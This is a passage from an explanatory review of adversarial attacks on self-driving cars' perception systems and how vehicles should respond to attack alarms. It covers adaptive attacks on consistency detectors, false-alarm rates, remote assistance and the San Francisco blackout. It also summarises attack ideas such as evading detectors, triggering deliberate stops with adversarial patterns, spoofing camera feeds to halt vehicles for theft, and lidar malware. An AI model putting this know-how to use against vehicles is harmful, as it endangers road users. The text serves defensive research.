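L_det and L_seg are the losses of the object detector and the segmentation model. L_con measures how similar the two models' candidate objects are before the software removes duplicates. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attack favours agreement over damage.

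| Attack | Object detector's mAP | Segmentation model's mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the object detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack raised the consistency score from 0.10 to 0.52 while still leaving both models practically useless. The clean average was 0.91, so the detector could still separate most attacked images from clean ones. Its AUC fell as β rose, but was still 0.95 at β = 0.995, the strongest setting shown. This result isn't directly comparable with the 99.9% for the best pairs of models, because the mAP figures match a pair with different backbones, which was not one of the best.

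This is better evidence than a test with unaware attackers would have given, but it doesn't show that the detector is robust, because a better attack might still succeed. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt on the most resistant of the ten detectors they tested, the detector would have seemed to work fairly well.

Two weaknesses in this attack also give reason to expect a stronger one. L_con compares candidate objects, many of which the software later discards, so it is only a rough substitute for the consistency score that the attacker wants to raise. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit take the remaining AUC of 0.95 as a sign that their loss could be better designed. The attack also had a harder goal than most attackers would choose, because it was meant to ruin the detection of every object while making the two models agree. An attacker who wants a car to run a stop sign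 only needs both models to miss that sign and can leave the other objects alone, which would keep the score high.

### Do physical limits favour the defender?

Carlini and Wagner's tests let attackers set every pixel. An attacker with a printer or a lamp has less control over the image, and must fool the detector as well as the vision model from every distance and angle. If a printed pattern evaded the detector in 95% of frames, and the frames were independent, it would have only a 36% chance of getting through 20 in a row without an alarm. Real frames aren't independent, and a carmaker might not want an alarm after a single suspicious frame, so the defender's advantage is probably smaller than this suggests.

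The 2026 *SoK* grades sensor errors partly by intensity, from those that look like ordinary faults to those that clearly exceed them. This points to a related difficulty for the attacker, because an error large enough to cause a crash may also be large enough to notice.

PercepGuard gives some evidence that physical limits help. When Man and colleagues let the attacker know PercepGuard's parameters, its detection rate fell to 85.6%, because the attacker could change the shape of a car's box as well as its label. They then gave PercepGuard the speed of its own car and the relative speed of the other object. This raised the detection rate in simulation to 99%, because a "person" who stays just ahead of a fast-moving car is implausible whatever the shape of the box. In real tests with a screen or a projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive. *PhySense*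 (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also reports that a consistency-based defence resisted adaptive attacks.

A later attack, described in *FlyTrap* (2025), did much better against PercepGuard. This physical attack makes systems that follow a target by camera come too close to it. The researchers designed one version to keep the target's bounding boxes plausible over time, and PercepGuard detected it only 2.8% of the time on average. PercepGuard's published false alarm rate is about 5%, so it may be less likely to raise an alarm during this attack than on ordinary footage. The test involved a different task from the one PercepGuard was designed for, so it doesn't show that its designers' 43 detections were luck.

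The results may differ because the attackers had different goals. Physical limits help the defender when the attacker needs an object to do something impossible, such as a pedestrian moving at the speed of traffic. A target that seems slightly nearer or farther than it is, or a car that seems to drift towards the next lane, breaks no physical rule. To detect attacks like these, the defender needs an independent measurement of the object's position.

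## What should a car do when it detects an attack?

When an attack detector raises an alarm, the car's software or a person still has to decide what to do. A response that prevents a crash during an attack may cause one if the alarm is false, so the choice depends heavily on how likely the alarm is to be real.

### How many alarms would be real?

A camera that takes 20 frames a second takes 72,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary frames raises 72 false alarms an hour. A small test can't rule out a rate this high. *AD²* reports no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.17% of ordinary samples would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. At 20 frames a second, that detector would raise about 120 false alarms an hour. CyberDet, the older detector in the same comparison, wrongly flagged 2.5% of the normal samples,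 which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour.

The rarity of attacks makes the problem worse. Suppose that one driving hour in 100,000 contains an attack, and that a detector raises the alarm in 99% of the hours with an attack and in 1% of the hours without one. In 100,000 hours it will probably catch the one attack, but it will also raise false alarms in about 1,000 normal hours. The chance that an alarm is real is

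P = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. The attack rate here is a guess, since nobody has measured the real one.

For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to be a thousand times rarer, occurring in about one of every 100,000 normal hours. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is that good, a carmaker would need about 300,000 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis driving ten hours a day could drive that many hours in a month, with the detector running but disconnected from the controls.

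### Waiting for more evidence

The car can wait for several suspicious frames before it reacts. If errors in different frames were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of frames would flag three in a row only about once in 14,000 hours. But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a shadow that sets off the detector in one frame will probably do so again 0.05 seconds later. Suppose a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 72 wrongly flagged frames an hour then come in about seven groups, and about six of these last at least three frames, so waiting for three frames reduces false alarms from about seven an hour to about six.

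Complaints about "phantom braking" suggest that real errors can last this long. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated 695,000 Teslas. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation, describes cars that typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing ahead of them. Many drivers reported this on sunny roads with shadows. One to three seconds is 20 to 60 frames, although the cars may have kept slowing after the error ended.

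Waiting also costs distance:

| Suspicious frames required | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 s | 2 m | 5 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 7 m | 17 m |
| 40 | 2 s | 28 m | 67 m |

In a city, a car travelling at 48 km/h that waits two seconds covers more than the 26 metres it needs to stop. Waiting three frames adds little distance at either speed.

An attacker can also exploit a rule that requires consecutive frames. In the *AD²* simulations, attacks on every 11th frame, roughly twice a second, still led to collisions in some runs. Such attacks would never produce three suspicious frames in a row. A rule that requires three suspicious frames within two seconds would catch them if the detector flags each attacked frame. If the detector's errors were independent, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every 19 hours. A different kind of evidence, such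 as a conflict with the map, probably helps more than extra frames, because a shadow that wrongly triggers the detector is unlikely to also cause a false conflict with the map.

Some safeguards need no attack detector. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) proposes requiring an obstacle to persist briefly before the car brakes hard, limiting abrupt changes in braking, and slowing the car when its perception becomes unstable. The first safeguard also delays braking for a real pedestrian, so the wait has to be short, and the safeguard wouldn't stop a false obstacle that lasts longer than the wait. The 2026 *SoK* describes how a false moving vehicle at medium range can persist long enough for the software to predict that it will be in the car's path, and the car then brakes hard.

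### Masking, cross-checking and slowing down

The mildest response is to ignore the suspect part of the image. This works well against a false obstacle if another sensor confirms that the road is clear. But it does not reveal a pedestrian that the attack has hidden, so the planner should treat the ignored area as unknown space, not as empty road.

*REVIVE* (2026) instead tries to restore the image from a blocked or dirty lens. The restored image goes to the object detector and never controls the car directly. If confidence in the restoration is low, the car should rely on its other sensors, drive in a restricted mode or stop. This caution is sensible because software that fills in a covered area could show an empty road where someone is standing.

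Switching to a backup works best when the car knows exactly what has gone wrong. In a test in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a vehicle detected a malicious software change within 0.030 seconds by comparing a code computed from the software with a trusted value. It restored the trusted version in another 0.002 seconds. In a driving test, the vehicle continued on backup perception after the tampering and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds later. This case is easy because changing the software changes the code, and the car has a clean copy to restore. A car that detects a sticker on a sign has no clean copy of the sign, except perhaps in its map.

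The car also has to stop relying on the sensor that is wrong. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes an attack that works from about 30 metres away by activating malware hidden in a lidar. The test vehicle's cameras worked normally, but the vehicle still hit an obstacle when the attack hid it from the lidar.

Most real-time recovery methods for drones use two controllers, according to *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025). One flies the normal mission. When the drone detects an attack, it switches to the other, which abandons the mission and tries to reach a safe area. *AD²* suggests a similar backup for cars but leaves it to future work.

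Slowing down gives the car more time whatever the cause of the alarm. Slowing from 48 to 30 km/h on dry asphalt halves the stopping distance, from about 26 metres to 13. The danger comes from traffic behind and seems to depend on how sharply the car brakes. NHTSA identified no collisions in the Tesla investigation, and drivers usually overrode the slowdown with the accelerator. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), which covers an investigation of Daimler trucks, counts 347 reports of possible false activations. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The manufacturer said that the vast majority of activations were very brief and slowed the truck by about 5 mph.

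These reports don't show the risk per activation, because people are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt, and trucks behave differently from cars. They are still a reason to ease off the accelerator rather than brake in an emergency stop when the only evidence of an attack is an alarm. A robotaxi also has no driver to override a mistake.

### Handing over to a person

In a car with driver assistance, the driver should already be watching the road, so a warning may be enough. At level 3, the driver may need several seconds to take over, and until then the car has to keep driving with a vision system that may be compromised. A robotaxi can ask a remote helper, who could often see at once that the car has mistaken a stop sign with stickers on it for a speed limit sign. But the helper can't react fast enough to prevent an imminent crash, and sees nothing useful if the attack has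 blinded the cameras. Remote help is safest once the car has slowed or stopped.

Asking a helper also works only while few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a helper to confirm that they may proceed. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

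According to Waymo's filing to the California regulator (2026), requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Emergency workers had to move two cars.

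Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. If each request takes a helper one minute, seven helpers can just about keep up with 800 cars that each send a request every two hours. If each car sends one every ten minutes, the company needs 80 helpers. The same surge could happen if a common shadow or a new software version set off an attack detector across the fleet.

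### Stopping

If a car can't continue safely, regulations require a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. The manoeuvre is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this state is only the least risky one available and may not be safe. The risk to a car stopped on the hard shoulder is very different from the risk to one stopped in a motorway lane.

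*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a manoeuvre doesn't count as minimal risk if the vehicle carries it out without analysing its surroundings. This is a problem during an attack on the cameras, because the car needs to see to choose a place to stop. If lidar and a map can still guide it to the kerb, pulling over is reasonable. If not, a slow stop in the lane with hazard lights may be the best option.

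Driverless cars have stopped in bad places even without an attack. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such incidents. The table also includes the stoppage in Wuhan that Gioino (2026) describes and one reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

| Place and time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
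| San Francisco, 2023 | About ten robotaxis stopped at once in the lanes of narrow streets and couldn't move | Tandon and colleagues |
| Austin, 2024 | Several pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp | Tandon and colleagues |
| Austin, 2026 | One reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle | Tandon and colleagues |
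| Wuhan, March 2026 | Over a hundred froze, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours | Gioino |
| San Francisco, November 2026 | Several couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams | Campbell |

In Wuhan, a suspected system failure triggered the safety stops, and Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries. Even if stopping is a defensible decision for each car, a hundred stopped cars can block a city's roads.

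Starting again after a stop is the least developed part of the response. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin find almost no further detail in the rules on how to do this, and think the remote operator is rather likely to make mistakes because of the sudden workload. If the attack is a patch on the sign ahead, the patch will still be there after the car has stopped, so the operator would have to confirm what the sign means or send the car another way.

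### Attacks that set off the alarm

If a car stops at every alarm, anyone who can trigger the alarm can stop traffic. Triggering the alarm is much easier than evading the detector. An attacker could print a well-known adversarial pattern and stick it on a wall, where it hides nothing from the car. A better detector makes this attack more reliable, because the pattern is adversarial and the detector correctly flags it.

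People have already exploited cautious behaviour in other ways, including the activists who used traffic cones in 2023. In a San Francisco prank, 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street, and the company disabled rides until the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) searched for such weaknesses in planning software. In one case, the attacker parks a vehicle in the automated car's lane, so that the car has to go around it, and places a cardboard box just off the road in front of the parked vehicle. Even if the cameras work perfectly, the planner mistakes this for a traffic queue and the car waits permanently.

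Some attackers want the car to stop safely. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes a thief who inserts images of stop signs or red lights into the video to halt the vehicle and steal it or its cargo. A car that pulls over at every alarm would help this thief.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Graded responses limit what an attacker gains from an alarm. Let p be the chance that an attack is real, B the harm that a response prevents if it is, and C the harm that the response causes if it isn't. The response is worthwhile if

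p × B > (1 − p) × C

With p at one in 1,000, B has to be at least 999 times as large as C. Stopping in a motorway lane will rarely meet that condition, but easing off the accelerator might, because its C is tiny. If the lidar and the map also contradict the camera, p rises and stronger responses become reasonable.

The right response depends on what the attack could change. A pattern on a blank wall may clearly be an attack but pose no danger, so the car can record it and drive on. If the pattern is on a sign at a junction where the map shows a stop sign, the car can stop at the line, check for traffic and continue. A false alarm there delays the car by a few seconds. If a stop sign suddenly appears on a motorway where the map shows none, the car should leave more distance to the car ahead and look again.

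Each response should also end once the car has passed the suspicious object, unless the fault persists. A poster then delays each car briefly instead of blocking the street. Grading responses can't solve every case, because if a strong lamp blinds a car's cameras, the car may have no safe choice except to stop. The operator can route other cars around that street, but this gives people who dislike robotaxis a way to keep them out.

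### Logs, warnings and repairs

A car can't fix the cause of an attack by itself, so it should save the evidence. A useful record includes the raw images, the other sensors' data, the detector's score, the car's position and the software version. It should start well before the alarm, since the false pedestrian in the thermal-camera experiments could appear minutes after the heat lamp had gone. Raw data matter because an attack can look like a breakdown. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* found that cutting off the lidar data triggered an emergency stop indistinguishable from one caused by an ordinary fault.

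Reports from several cars can help distinguish a local cause from random errors. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of passes by a sign, independently for each car. The chance that at least three of ten cars raise a false alarm at the same sign is then about one in 9,000. Such a cluster is a reason to inspect the sign, but it doesn't prove an attack, because a shadow or an odd billboard could cause false alarms in every car with the same software.

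*SECREDAS* (2023) gives a possible format for warnings. Its software looks for anomalies in the messages that vehicles exchange and reports the type of anomaly and the evidence for it. A similar report about a road sign could warn other cars before they reach it. Those cars would need to check who sent the report, and preferably wait for a second one, because a forged warning could otherwise stop them all.

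The operator can then tell the road authority, which can send somebody to clean or replace the sign. Until that happens, the operator can mark the sign's location and true meaning on the fleet's map. Similarly, since the power cut, Waymo can mark a region as having a blackout so that its cars need less confirmation there, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Clearing stopped cars also takes coordination, because some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

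Software updates can fix a weakness in every car at once. Tesla released two in early 2022 to address unexpected slowing, and NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may not explain the whole decline, because complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity. If a fix takes time, the operator can restrict where the cars drive. Waymo suspended interstate driving in November 2026 and two days later announced a recall, carried out through a software update, over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

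Outsiders can rarely check how well any of this works. Waymo normally keeps its data on stopped cars confidential. It released the blackout figures voluntarily but didn't break the 1,593 stops down by cause. Regular counts of stops by cause, with suspected attacks as a separate category, would let regulators and researchers estimate how common attacks and false alarms are without telling anyone how to carry out an attack.
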